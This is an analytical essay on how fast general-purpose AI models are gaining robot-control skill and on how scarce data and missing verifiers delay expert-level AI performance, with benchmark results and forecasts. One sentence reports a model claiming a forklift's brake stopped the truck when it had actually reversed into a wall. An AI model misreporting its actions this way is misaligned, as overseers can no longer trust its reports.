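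*OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI moved its robotics researchers into its main research group in November because models such as Astra had turned out to be able to control robots directly. At the start of the year, OpenAI's researchers had expected to use video-generation models like Sora as the basis for robot control. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, read the move as a sign that OpenAI sees robotics as "no longer a special problem".

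### Speed, cost and the division of labour

Astra makes decisions far too slowly for most physical work. 数智前线's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026) reports that each decision takes 18.56 seconds and describes a test in which putting a pen in a holder took four hours and cost $55. A BMW production line allows 37 seconds to load a part, enough time for about two decisions.

The problem is worse for legged robots. The Galbot team's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) describes a simulated 30-second run that required 250 calls to Astra, averaging 39.86 seconds each. The simulator was paused for the 2.8 hours these calls took. The team had better results in navigation, where a robot can stop while the model computes its next move. Astra correctly followed 92% of a set of route instructions and found the target in 82% of object searches, although its searches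 included long detours.

The obvious remedy is to have the large model direct a small, fast policy that makes the movements. In one test described by 数智前线, Astra reviewed the candidate movements that a trained policy proposed, and the success rate rose from 5.83% to 25.83% without new recordings or retraining. The Galbot team combined Astra with π0.5 and reached 48% on part of RoboDojo. In Anthropic's July tests, by contrast, supervision had lowered the success rate of a policy that could already do its tasks. The policies and tasks differ, so the comparison doesn't prove that the newer models are better supervisors, but a weak policy leaves more room for improvement.

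*VICTR* (2026), which presents a method for teaching robot policies from examples, includes a pilot study with similar results. Astra wrote its own program to send hand positions to the robot 30 times a second and enforce safety stops, then planned one to three seconds of movement at a time. Astra planned well, but the specialised policies were better at physical execution. Demonstrations of the task also helped Astra less than they helped π0.5.

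A general-purpose model can also produce training data for a faster robot-control model. In *Gym-Anything for Robotics*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 write programs for two simulated tasks with a gift box, such as taking off the lid without disturbing the box. The programs could read the exact position of every object from the simulator, and they succeeded from 96.7% of 2,048 starting arrangements. The researchers then trained π0.5 on 1,000 of the successful runs, giving it only the camera images and joint readings a real robot would have. Its success rate rose from 0% to 53%, the same as Opus 5.5 achieved by controlling the robot step by step, and it finished in about two minutes, compared with 29 for Opus 5.5. Nobody has yet shown that the trained π0.5 works on a physical robot.

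Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, told Williams that Astra is too large to run on board a robot, so a robot would still need a small model for when its internet connection fails. A fast local policy would also meet that need. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, thinks one large model could eventually do both the reasoning and the movement.

### The Robot Intelligence Index

Scores from so many benchmarks are hard to combine. Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, does it with a rating much like those of chess players. Its Robot Intelligence Index compares models that have scores on the same benchmarks, and a lead in rating translates into odds:

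odds of outscoring a rival on the same benchmark = 10^(lead / 400)

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) rates π0, the best model in its index in October 2024, at about 1250 and GPT-6.2 Astra at 2051. On this scale, a lead of 120 points doubles the odds that one model outscores another, and a lead of 400 multiplies them by ten. With a lead of about 800 points, Astra would outscore π0 about 100 times for every time π0 outscored Astra.

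For two years, the leading model's odds of beating π0 doubled about every five months. Since September they have doubled about every five weeks, and Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra together added 281 points in eight days. Language models now hold the top two places, ahead of every dedicated robot model. The dedicated models are still improving at the earlier rate.

These odds exaggerate progress if read as a measure of ability. A model that scored 12% on every benchmark where π0 scored 10% would win every comparison, though both would fail at nearly everything. Playground also reports a more concrete measure, the share of tasks on which the best policy succeeds in at least four out of five attempts. Across the five benchmarks it has followed since January 2025, that share is now 43%, up from 25% three months earlier and 17% a year before that. Performance on precision tasks, where Playground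 found no measurable progress in that year, also improved a great deal in the last three months.

On the hardest real-robot tasks in RoboDojo, the top language model still succeeds in only one attempt in ten. Each success takes about 30 minutes and $115 in computing, most of which goes to failed attempts. A single attempt takes about three minutes and costs about $12.

### Independent tests

Three research groups have tested general-purpose models on tasks they designed, entirely or almost entirely in simulation, and none found a model close to reliable.

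*RoboQuest* (Liu, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) tests models that control a wheeled robot arm in simulated kitchens. Each of its ten tasks requires the robot to find hidden information, for example by lifting a mug to read the label underneath or comparing the weights of parcels to find the odd one. The robot ends an attempt by pressing a button, and any mistake fails the whole attempt. Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 23.8% of its 500 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 23.2%.

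The researchers also tested the necessary movements separately, with the hidden information supplied in advance. Astra then succeeded 80% of the time. It picked up and placed objects in 95% of trials but opened drawers and cabinets in only half. In the full tasks, 39% of Astra's failures came from stopping the search too early, 25% from making a wrong decision with the evidence in view, and 23% from poor execution. In most cases where a needed object stayed hidden, the drawer or box containing it had appeared in the robot's camera images several times, but the model had never opened it. Models also lost many points on ROAM-Bench by looking in too few places.

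RoboQuest also shows that a specialised policy may gain little from a moderate amount of robot data. Liu and colleagues trained π0.5 on 5,000 recorded demonstrations (366 hours) of the same ten tasks, and it succeeded once in 500 attempts. A general-purpose model with no training on these tasks did far better. The comparison somewhat favours the general-purpose model, because most of these tasks require remembering what was seen earlier in an attempt, which π0.5 cannot do.

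Aggarwal and Welleck used US occupational data to choose tasks by economic value. Claude Opus 5.5 agents built 25 simulations of work such as welding, filleting fish and driving a forklift, while other agents checked the physics and the scoring. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Opus 5.5 each had three hours per task, and none completed any of the 25 test tasks. This result may overstate how far the models are behind human workers. The checking agents made sure that each movement in a task was possible, sometimes by adding an artificial force, but nobody had to show that the simulated robot could finish the whole job, and no person tried the tasks with the same controls.

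On 25 easier tasks, the models sometimes succeeded, but less often with more complicated robot bodies. Astra completed 29% of the tasks for fixed arms, 20% for a wheeled robot with two arms, and none of the three for humanoids. Opus 5.5, however, scored a goal with a humanoid. It found that the robot could not stay upright, so it designed a kick that struck the ball as the robot fell.

In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) present the Embodied Agent Arena, a set of 1,000 cases that range from estimating distances in pictures to controlling a robot arm. The three best models each completed between 42% and 48% of the 182 arm tasks.

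| Success rate | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embodied Agent Arena, tasks with an arm | 41.8% | 47.8% | 44.0% |
| RoboQuest | 23.2% | 13.8% | 23.8% |
| Gym-Anything for Robotics, easier tasks | 24% | 32% | not tested |
| Gym-Anything for Robotics, test tasks | 0% | 0% | not tested |

The models rank differently from test to test, and none dominates as Astra did in the first weeks of September. All of these tests used the original GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra would probably do better, since it doubled its predecessor's score on XDOF's real robots.

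### Where the skill came from

The jump could come from programming skill. Across the 21 language models in Playground's index, those that score higher on coding benchmarks mostly rate higher on robots too, with a rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order. Programming skill could plausibly help because a model with a coding agent's tools can write its own control software, as Astra did for *VICTR*. Astra also used knowledge from text. In the forklift simulation, it found the brake by reading the manual of a real Toyota forklift, but it then reported that the brake had stopped the truck when the truck had reversed into a wall.

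The correlation of 0.81 could also arise because the companies with the most computing power build models that are better at everything. The newest models also do not fit the pattern. Playground fitted a trend to the 13 language models released before October, including GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra rates 382 points above what its coding scores predict, which means nine times the predicted odds, and Fable 5.2 rates 190 points above. Both remain well above the trend when Playground also accounts for a general intelligence index. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon improved more than GPT-6.2 Astra on coding but gained only 70 points on robots, compared with 317 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Coding skill therefore explains little of the November jump, though it may explain much of the September one.

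Better spatial skill is another possible explanation. In Anthropic's July tests, the best model succeeded five times as often with a cursor that reported distances, so a model that could judge those distances from the image should gain just as much. When Aggarwal and Welleck let Opus 5.5 read the simulator's exact record of every object, its average score on first attempts rose from 0.14 to 0.34 out of 1. Astra's spatial skill did improve sharply, as its much higher score than GPT-5.6 Sol's on ROAM-Bench showed. Ding and colleagues' small model became better at pointing to objects in robot workspaces after training on browser puzzles alone.

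But controlling a robot takes more than answering questions about space. In the Embodied Agent Arena, Qwen-Max scored 68.9% on spatial reasoning and Astra scored 69.4%, yet Qwen-Max completed 9.3% of the robot-arm tasks and Astra completed 41.8%. If spatial skill is behind the jump, it must be a more practical kind, such as noticing that the gripper is two centimetres too far left and correcting it.

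Playground favours a third explanation, that AI companies have begun training their general-purpose models specifically for robots. It cites the excess over the coding trend as evidence but concedes that public results cannot identify the cause. Neither of its controls tests spatial skill, so a jump in that skill between September and November would produce the same data.

Circumstantial evidence makes it plausible that some general-purpose models were trained for robots. 凤凰网科技's *刚开出330万元年薪抢人，OpenAI突然撤销机器人团队，行业要变天了！* (2026) relays a Business Insider investigation of a San Francisco laboratory where OpenAI has collected robot data since February 2025, with about 100 collectors working in three shifts. OpenAI has not published what Astra was trained on, and its explanation to Fortune leaves open whether the laboratory's recordings were included, although press accounts often describe the model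 as having no special training for robots. The uneven results across companies also fit the idea that only some of them chose to train for robots. OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far above the trend, while Gemini 4 Carbon and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro are close to it.

The September jump seems to come mostly from transfer of coding and spatial skill, while the November jump probably comes partly from training on robots. A company could settle the question by training the same model with and without robot data. Outsiders could get partial evidence by building a robot with an unusual body that no laboratory could have trained its models on, and checking whether the newest models still perform above the coding trend.

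The two explanations weaken different premises of the lag argument. If the skill transferred, the fourth premise is false for picking things up and moving them, though still largely true for fitting a puzzle piece or balancing on two legs. If the companies trained on robot tasks instead, the fourth premise still holds, but the third looks weaker, because two companies supplied much of the missing practice within a few months of deciding it was worth having.

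## Does scarce data delay expert-level performance?

If OpenAI and Anthropic did train their newest models on robot tasks, the shortage of robot practice cost them money and perhaps delayed them by a few months. Money may not end other shortages so quickly. A shortage only adds expense if a company can end it by paying more people or running more machines at once, but it causes a delay if ending it takes a fixed amount of calendar time. Ten thousand people wearing cameras for eight hours a day would record a million hours in 13 working days, but no number of people can find out this year whether a new roof will leak in ten years.

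### Four shortages

A field can lack text, recorded actions, any record of what its experts know, or a verifier. Each shortage limits AI differently and has different possible substitutes.

| What is missing | Example | Why it slows AI | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Fijian, or a programming language with few users | The model rarely meets the field's rules and facts in pretraining | Generated or machine-translated text, transfer from a related field, documents to consult |
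| Recorded actions | Video of a cook's hands | The model sees results but not the forces and joint angles behind them | Remote operation, sensor gloves, simulation |
| A record of tacit knowledge | A machinist's reason for starting with a thicker bar | Nothing the model reads contains it | Interviews with experts, or rediscovery by trial and error |
| A verifier | Whether a research plan is a good one | Reinforcement learning has nothing reliable to reward | Simulators, self-play, people or large models as judges |

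Several of the substitutes also need a verifier. A model can write its own practice text, but unless something checks the text, the next model learns the mistakes in it. Self-play, in which a program learns by competing against itself, needs rules that determine who won. Rediscovering an expert's know-how by trial and error requires a way to tell good trials from bad ones. The lack of a verifier is therefore likely to do more harm than its listing as one of four rows suggests.

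### Facts that appear rarely

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) measured how a language model's accuracy on trivia questions varies with the number of relevant documents in its pretraining data. For a question about where the poet Dante was born, the relevant documents were those that mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when about ten documents were relevant and more than 55% when about 10,000 were. Accuracy therefore rose by roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in relevant documents.

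The researchers also tested whether rare facts are just harder. On another set of questions, people who could read the relevant passage did best on the questions with the fewest documents, the opposite of the models' pattern. The researchers also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time after deleting every relevant document for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell significantly on the questions that had lost many documents. The deletions removed about 30% of the training text, so the second model also had less training overall, but the result is much better evidence of cause than a correlation.

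Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model might need a quadrillion parameters, thousands of times as many as BLOOM, to do well on questions about rare facts by memory alone. Letting the model look up documents was more promising, because a model that can consult one relevant page has less need to see thousands in training. Answering these questions then became mostly a matter of finding the right page. Skills are harder to look up, since reading a page about Fijian grammar isn't enough to learn to translate the language.

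### Languages that few people write

In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) had 53 models translate English sentences into 29 languages and back. Three language models scored how much of the meaning survived, from 0 to 1. All three researchers work for RWS TrainAI, which sells language data to AI developers, but they checked the scoring against three professional linguists and found good agreement.

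German scored 0.88 and Fijian 0.29. Across the 29 languages, scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of each language's share of Common Crawl, a huge public copy of the web. Statistically, the share of web text accounts for about three-quarters of the variation in scores. German's share is about 60,000 times Fijian's, or nearly five powers of ten, so between these two languages each tenfold drop in share goes with a drop of about 0.12 in the score.

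Maltese has one of the smallest shares but scored about 0.74. Burkert and colleagues attribute this to its status as an official language of the European Union, which brings carefully translated documents and steady institutional support. A modest amount of text that pairs each sentence with its translation seems to help far more than its volume suggests.

The gap has also narrowed quickly. Between the earliest model, from May 2024, and the latest, from June 2026, the average score on the ten languages with the least support rose from 0.33 to 0.51, while the average on the best-supported languages rose from 0.82 to 0.85. The gap narrowed partly because the strong languages had little room to improve. But the weak languages gained 0.18, which, at 0.12 for each tenfold increase in text, is the gain expected from about thirty times as much text. The amount of Fijian or Dzongkha on the web is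 unlikely to have grown thirtyfold in two years. Better transfer from other languages probably explains much of the gain, along with data that companies bought or generated.

Generated text may help make up for scarce data. According to *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation* (2025), earlier studies of Arabic and several Indian languages found that models pretrained on machine-translated text did as well as models pretrained on text by native writers, though nobody had established whether this holds for larger models. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) found that training aimed at a particular language helped most for the languages with the least data.

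Models are further from expert command of a language than these translation scores suggest. Burkert and colleagues also had linguists write sentences that depend on grammatical features English lacks, and the two best models judged about 68% of them correctly, where guessing would give 50%. The linguists kept the sentences that fooled several models, so the models do much better on ordinary errors. But professional editors need the kind of precision this test covers, and few texts explain it.

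### Programming languages with almost no code

Programming languages are a better test because researchers can pose the same problem in each one and check the answers by computer. In *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026) translated 227 hard programming problems into nine languages and gave them to four models from 2024 and 2025.

| Languages | Public projects on GitHub, per language | Problems solved at the first attempt |
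|---|---|---|
| Python, Java | 18.7 to 21.5 million | 59–89% |
| R, Lua, Haskell, Julia, Racket | 22,200 to 981,000 | 27–84% |
| Gleam, MoonBit | 400 to 2,900 | 0–1% |

The percentages are ranges across models and languages. The first two ranges largely overlap, even though Python has nearly a thousand times as many projects as Racket, but success then drops sharply. Timing also contributes to the drop. The first stable versions of Gleam and MoonBit came out in 2024, around or after the time developers finished collecting training text for several of the models, so those models had seen almost nothing of either language.

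Giagnorio and colleagues then further pretrained open models on the little public code available, from about 2,400 projects. This raised success from almost nothing to about 15%. Also copying over the instruction-following ability of another version of the same model raised it above 25%. A few thousand projects therefore brought the models close to the lowest success rates for languages with tens of thousands of projects.

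A verifier can make up for missing text as well. *Agnostics* (Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues, 2025) used 5,369 contest problems that specify only what a program should read and print, so one checking program could mark solutions in any language. The researchers used this checker to train a small open model, with four billion parameters, by reinforcement learning. Public code collections hold about a hundred times as much Python as Fortran, and before this training the model solved 0% of the Fortran test problems. Afterward it solved 15%. In OCaml, another sparsely documented language, its score rose from 1% to 7%. Preparing the system for each of these two languages took the researchers about an hour.

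Before training, the Fortran model wrote a correct program in only 0.09% of attempts. Training compared 32 attempts at each problem, so if the successes were spread evenly, about one group in 35 contained a success to reward. That was enough to begin learning, and over the whole run the model wrote 11,400 working programs, compared with 158 from the untrained model in the same number of attempts. Training on good examples without a verifier helped much less. The researchers paid $96 for about 2,000 Fortran solutions by a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, but training on them raised the small model's success rate only to 3%. Reinforcement learning with the verifier did not improve two even smaller models, perhaps because the problems were too hard for them.

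When training text is scarce, a verifier can help produce more of it. Physicists use a program called Form for very long algebraic calculations. Its language is so rare that, without documentation, no tested model wrote a valid program for any task in one set of 100, according to *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026). The researchers had a leading model write candidate programs, ran them in Form, sent the error messages back for repair and trained on the programs that worked.

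The largest gain came without any training. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) posed 80 short problems in languages that programmers invented as jokes or puzzles, such as Brainfuck, which has eight commands, and Shakespeare, whose programs read like the dialogue of a play. Leading models solved all the problems in Python but at most 11% in any of the puzzle languages. Three months later, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested some of the same models in a workspace where they could save files and run code any number of times. GPT-5.4 then solved 99.7% of the problems across four of the puzzle languages.

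| What GPT-5.4 could do | Brainfuck problems solved |
|---|---|
| Read the language's documentation and answer once | 2.5% |
| Correct its answer up to five times after seeing the output | 6% |
| Run code freely, but write all the Brainfuck itself | 36% |
| Run code freely, and write Python programs that produce the Brainfuck | 99% |

The two studies used slightly different rules, so the steps are not exactly comparable, but that difference is far too small to explain the overall rise. The model had no more Brainfuck to learn from than before. It used its skill in Python and a Brainfuck interpreter, which it could run without limit to check its programs. Weaker models in the same workspace gained little, and Claude Haiku 4.5 solved only 25% of problems across the four languages.

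In one follow-up experiment, Sharma and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a written summary of the stronger models' strategy, and it still solved 12 of 80 Brainfuck problems, the same as before. When they gave it a small library of working helper code, without any solutions, it solved 64. If the same is true of machinists' tacit knowledge, interviewing them may help a model less than giving it the fixtures, calculators and checking tools they use.

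### When few human examples were enough

AlphaZero, which mastered Go without studying human games, shows how much a system can learn from a verifier. A neural network estimated which moves were promising and who was winning, and a search program used those estimates to look ahead. Training then adjusted the network to predict the moves the search had preferred and the eventual winner. Better estimates made the search stronger, which gave the network better moves to learn from. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2018) reports that the chess version played 44 million games against itself in nine hours. A person playing 20 games a day would need about 6,000 years to play that many.

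AlphaZero could train this way because a computer can simulate a board game perfectly. It rediscovered the openings that human players had worked out over centuries, so a system need not have a record of expert knowledge if it can run as many trials as it needs and check the results exactly. Toner adds that a system trained to imitate people tends towards human level, a limit that doesn't apply to learning from a verifier.

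AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shape a protein folds into, is often cited as a success with little data because it learned from only about 170,000 known structures, far less data than a language model's training text. Biologists had spent five decades collecting those structures, often taking months or years over one, and had published them in a standard format. The measured structures also served as a verifier, because anyone could withhold a new one and compare the prediction with it. In a blind contest in 2020, AlphaFold's median score was about 92 out of 100, and researchers regard 90 as roughly as good as a laboratory measurement.

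AlphaFold also had a much larger source of data. A protein is a chain of building blocks, and biologists have read the sequences of hundreds of millions of proteins without knowing their shapes. Suppose that a positively charged block and a negatively charged one are far apart in the chain but touch when the protein folds. If a mutation reverses one charge, the protein may stop working unless a second mutation reverses the other. Across many related proteins, the two positions therefore tend to change together, which suggests that they touch. AlphaFold combines these hints with what it learned from the known structures. Its developers also had an early version predict structures for about 350,000 other sequences, then trained AlphaFold on the confident predictions, a form of synthetic data.

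Scarce data still matters in protein structure prediction. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that accuracy drops substantially for proteins with fewer than about 30 related sequences. AlphaFold thus still needs data, but it uses one kind in place of another.

Physical trades have few such advantages. A cutting simulator leaves out clamps and tool wear, and workshops have no public archive of finished jobs in a standard format. Spatial puzzles are closer to chess because a program can generate and check an unlimited number of them. Ding and colleagues used this method to train their small model.

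### Comparisons with professionals

If shortages of data delay AI, the delay should appear when AI competes with professionals in many fields. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gathered 240 finished freelance projects, each with the client's brief and the freelancer's work. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least equal to the freelancer's. In October 2025, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects, mostly small ones that together made up only 1.2% of the total value. In November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 reached about 21%.

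The early successes were mainly in sound editing, advertisements and logos, report writing, and code for interactive charts. Agents did badly at architecture, video games and web development, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute partly to their inability to check and correct complex visual work. Some agents submitted a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next. Neither logos nor reports have an automatic verifier, but both have a vast supply of examples, so these results favour the data explanation. The later rise doesn't favour it, because the score rose sixteenfold in thirteen months, and the public supply of floor plans and game files can't have grown much in that time. Unless the companies bought a great deal of private work, they found other ways to improve their agents.

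OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers more occupations. Professionals in 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, supplied tasks from their own work. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared the human's and the model's results without knowing which was which. The best model in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* lists software developers, editors and government grants specialists among the occupations where AI did best. Unit tests can check some of a developer's work, but nothing comparable exists for an editor's, so AI doesn't seem to need a verifier to come close to professionals when examples are plentiful.

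The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Opus 4.1 beat professionals on 14% of plain-text tasks, 45% of spreadsheets and 48% of slide presentations. If the amount of training text determined performance, plain text should have had the highest rate. Patwardhan and colleagues caution that plain text and slides tend to come from different occupations, so the file format may not be the cause.

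Rankings of occupations are also imprecise. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model, won or tied against experts 46% of the time in arts and media, with an uncertainty interval of 28% to 66%. According to the paper, its intervals do not establish an order among the categories.

Neither index provides much evidence on physical trades. The freelance projects exclude physical labour, and GDPval excludes manual work and tasks that depend heavily on tacit knowledge. These kinds of work should have the longest delays if the lag argument is right, so comparing only the remaining occupations will tend to understate the effect of missing records.

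AI can also lag in fields that are not physical. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, luck alone moves a score by about five points, so the best model's result was barely distinguishable from guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored close to chance and one scored below it.

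Researchers publish an enormous number of papers, so there is no general shortage of text for learning to judge research proposals. But they rarely publish the proposals they rejected or their reasons for rejecting them. There is also no quick way to check a proposal, because finding out whether an idea was good means doing the research. Models have made very fast progress in mathematics, where researchers write in much the same way but proofs can be checked. This comparison gives some support to the view that a lack of recorded judgments and ways to check answers holds AI back more than a lack of text does.

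### Why the raw correlation misleads

The amount of data in a field almost certainly correlates strongly with AI's progress in it, but this does not prove that data caused the progress, because fields with more data also tend to have ways to check results and investors to fund the work.

In an invented example, 40 of 100 fields have both many records and a good verifier, 40 have neither, and 20 have only one. Suppose AI reaches expert level in three years in fields with a verifier and in eight years in fields without one, and that records make no difference.

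| | Good verifier | No good verifier | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many records | 40 fields, 3 years | 10 fields, 8 years | 4 years |
| Few records | 10 fields, 3 years | 40 fields, 8 years | 7 years |

Fields with many records seem to reach expert level three years sooner, even though the records had no effect. This becomes clear only when fields in the same column are compared, and that comparison depends on the 20 mixed fields. A real sample may have few mixed fields, and they may be unusual.

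A field may also have plenty of data because AI is already advancing there, since companies pay for recordings in fields they think promising, as they have in robotics. Outsiders usually cannot see the data used to train commercial models. *Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data* (2026) found that models did better in Hausa, which has BBC and Voice of America news services, than in Fongbe, which has almost no presence online. The researchers thought training data was the most likely explanation but could not test this, because neither OpenAI nor Google discloses how much of each language it trains on.

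The studies of human languages have this weakness too. *ALEE* (2026) measured how well models represent the meaning of sentences and found rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.73 with the amount of text in each language. But *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) notes that languages with little text may also differ in how a model splits words into tokens, genre variety and text quality. The programming experiments are more informative because researchers changed one thing and kept the rest nearly constant. However, they are limited because a model that knows Python already understands loops, sorting and arithmetic, but has less knowledge to carry over into welding.

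### A study that could separate the causes

A convincing study would start from a list of perhaps 200 fields, drawn from paid work at a fixed date so that AI researchers' interests don't bias the selection. For each field, it would record when AI first matched the median professional in blind comparisons at a stated level of reliability. Fields that AI has not mastered would stay in the sample, marked "not by 2026", since dropping them would remove the longest delays.

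The researchers would then measure each possible cause separately, as it stood before the companies began to invest:

- the amount of text about the field;
- the hours of recordings that include forces and movements;
- the share of experts' decisions whose reasons appear in any record, which observers could estimate by following practitioners for a week;
- the time and cost of one check, and how often the check agrees with experts;
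- the money that developers spent on the field each year.

A simple model would multiply a baseline chance of success by a factor for each cause:

chance of reaching expert level this year = baseline × *a*^(text) × *b*^(actions) × *c*^(recorded reasons) × *d*^(checks) × *e*^(spending)

Each exponent is the number of powers of ten by which a field differs from a typical one. If *a* were 1.3, ten times as much text would raise the chance each year by 30%. A field with a 10% chance each year takes ten years on average, and one with ten times as much text, at 13%, takes 7.7, so the tenfold shortage adds a little over two years. If *d* were 3, a tenfold cheaper check would cut the average wait from ten years to 3.3.

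The overlap between the causes would make these factors hard to estimate. If the other measures predict a share *R*² of the variation in text, the study needs 1/(1 − *R*²) times as many fields to be as precise as it would be without overlap. At *R*² = 0.8, it needs five times as many, so 200 fields would give only as much precision as 40.

An experiment would separate the effects of scarce recordings and missing verifiers. A foundation could pick 40 neglected trades at random and divide them into four groups of ten. It would pay for recordings in one group, a verifier in another, both in a third and neither in the last, then test the same models on all 40 trades every few months. If recordings and a verifier each helped about as much alone as together, either would be enough. If the models improved only on the trades with both, progress would require both.

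### Delay or cost

Until someone does this, the cases so far can be sorted by whether the field had many records and whether it had a good verifier.

| | Good verifier | No good verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Many records | Mathematics, Python, Go: AI matched or passed experts | Editing, report writing: close to professionals |
| Few records | Brainfuck: the strongest model solved nearly every test problem | Judging research proposals, unusual machining jobs: still behind |

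Go belongs in the top row because people have recorded a great many games, although AlphaZero used none of them.

A shortage of training text seems to hold AI models back, though for facts, looking things up largely makes up for it. In programming, the strongest models make up for it almost entirely with a verifier and their skill in a related language. Human languages are harder because no program can check a translation exactly, and the gap between languages with little text and those with plenty is narrowing but has not closed.

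A shortage of recorded actions also looks like mostly a matter of money. Once investors paid for it, robotics companies went from about one year's worth of recordings to more than a hundred years' worth in little more than a year. Touch would be the exception if it proves essential, because the cheap recordings leave it out and companies would have to start again with other equipment. Even that would take money and perhaps a year or two of engineering.

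Where there is a good verifier, AI can rediscover tacit knowledge that nobody wrote down, though this takes extra work. Without one, it has to learn from practitioners and wait for rare problems to occur in their work. A fault that affects one job in a thousand appears about once every two years in a shop that does 500 jobs a year. A company that recorded 1,000 such shops would see it about 500 times a year, so large-scale recording can shorten the wait if the shops agree to it and someone notes what went wrong.

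The lack of a verifier is the shortage most likely to delay expert-level performance, and it does so when results arrive late. Rounds of reinforcement learning have to run one after another, so if each round takes a time *T* and the model needs *n* rounds, training takes at least *n* × *T*, however many trials run in parallel. Twenty rounds take under half an hour if each takes 80 seconds, as it might with short programs, and twenty years if each has to wait a year for a seal to wear out. Records of old seals can replace some of the rounds if anyone kept them. Laboratories can also age seals faster with heat and pressure, but someone has to wait for a seal to fail at normal speed at least once to check whether the fast test predicts slow failures.

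## Forecasts of how long the gap will last

Forecasts of how long AI's manual skills will lag behind its office skills range from almost nothing to several decades. Forecasters disagree mostly about whether slow trials and a lack of verifiers will keep delaying progress, or whether money, simulators and AI itself will soon remove these obstacles.

Karvonen calls the period in which AI does much of the office work but little of the skilled manual work an "automation gap window", and does not say how long it will last. Karvonen expects this window for the same reasons as in the lag argument, and the main evidence is the failed machining plans. Politics could also prolong it. After seeing office workers quickly lose their jobs, manual workers might oppose further AI research to protect their own. But if factories became the bottleneck in technology or in an arms race, governments would have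 a strong reason to override that opposition.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects hardly any gap. According to Karvonen, Amodei worried about a world in which AI automates only 30% of jobs and sets the people who held them against everyone else, but he predicted that nearly all jobs would go at the same time, leaving everyone "in the same boat". He could be right even if AI masters physical tasks somewhat later. If offices take ten years to reorganise around AI, a lag of two or three years in ability would hardly show in employment figures.

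Rodney Brooks expects the gap to close slowly. If he is right that hands cannot become skilful without touch, the companies filming millions of hours of manual work are collecting the wrong data, and some of the time spent on it will not help close the gap. Robots in Life says Brooks has been right about robotics hype for forty years, but raises the possibility that he is now underestimating a revolution, given the 15,200 humanoid robots shipped by March 2026. Shipments are weak evidence against him, because a laboratory may buy a humanoid to study how it walks. Stronger evidence would be robots without touch sensors becoming reliable at jobs like fitting a puzzle piece into its slot.

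### Forecasts with dates

Few forecasters have given dates for both sides of the gap. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI takes over all programming at the start of 2027 and reaches superintelligence, ability far beyond that of people, by the end of the year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July they raised that to about 75%. The scenario covers 33 months, so at 75% of the pace it would take 44 and end in late 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect it to take longer, because growth in computing power and research staff should slow. In February, Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding was 2029, with about a year from there to superintelligence. Lifland's was the early 2030s, with about two years.

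Neither of them gives a date for robots or machinists there. Their view still implies a fairly short gap, since a superintelligent system should be able to work out how to train a robot, though it would have to wait for the robot to be built.

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reported much later dates. It asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting world events, said 2047. The question leaves out manual work, so the forecasts cover only one side of the gap. It also sets a demanding standard, because the date depends on the last occupation in which AI reaches that level. The panel answered before the mathematics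 and robotics results of the autumn.

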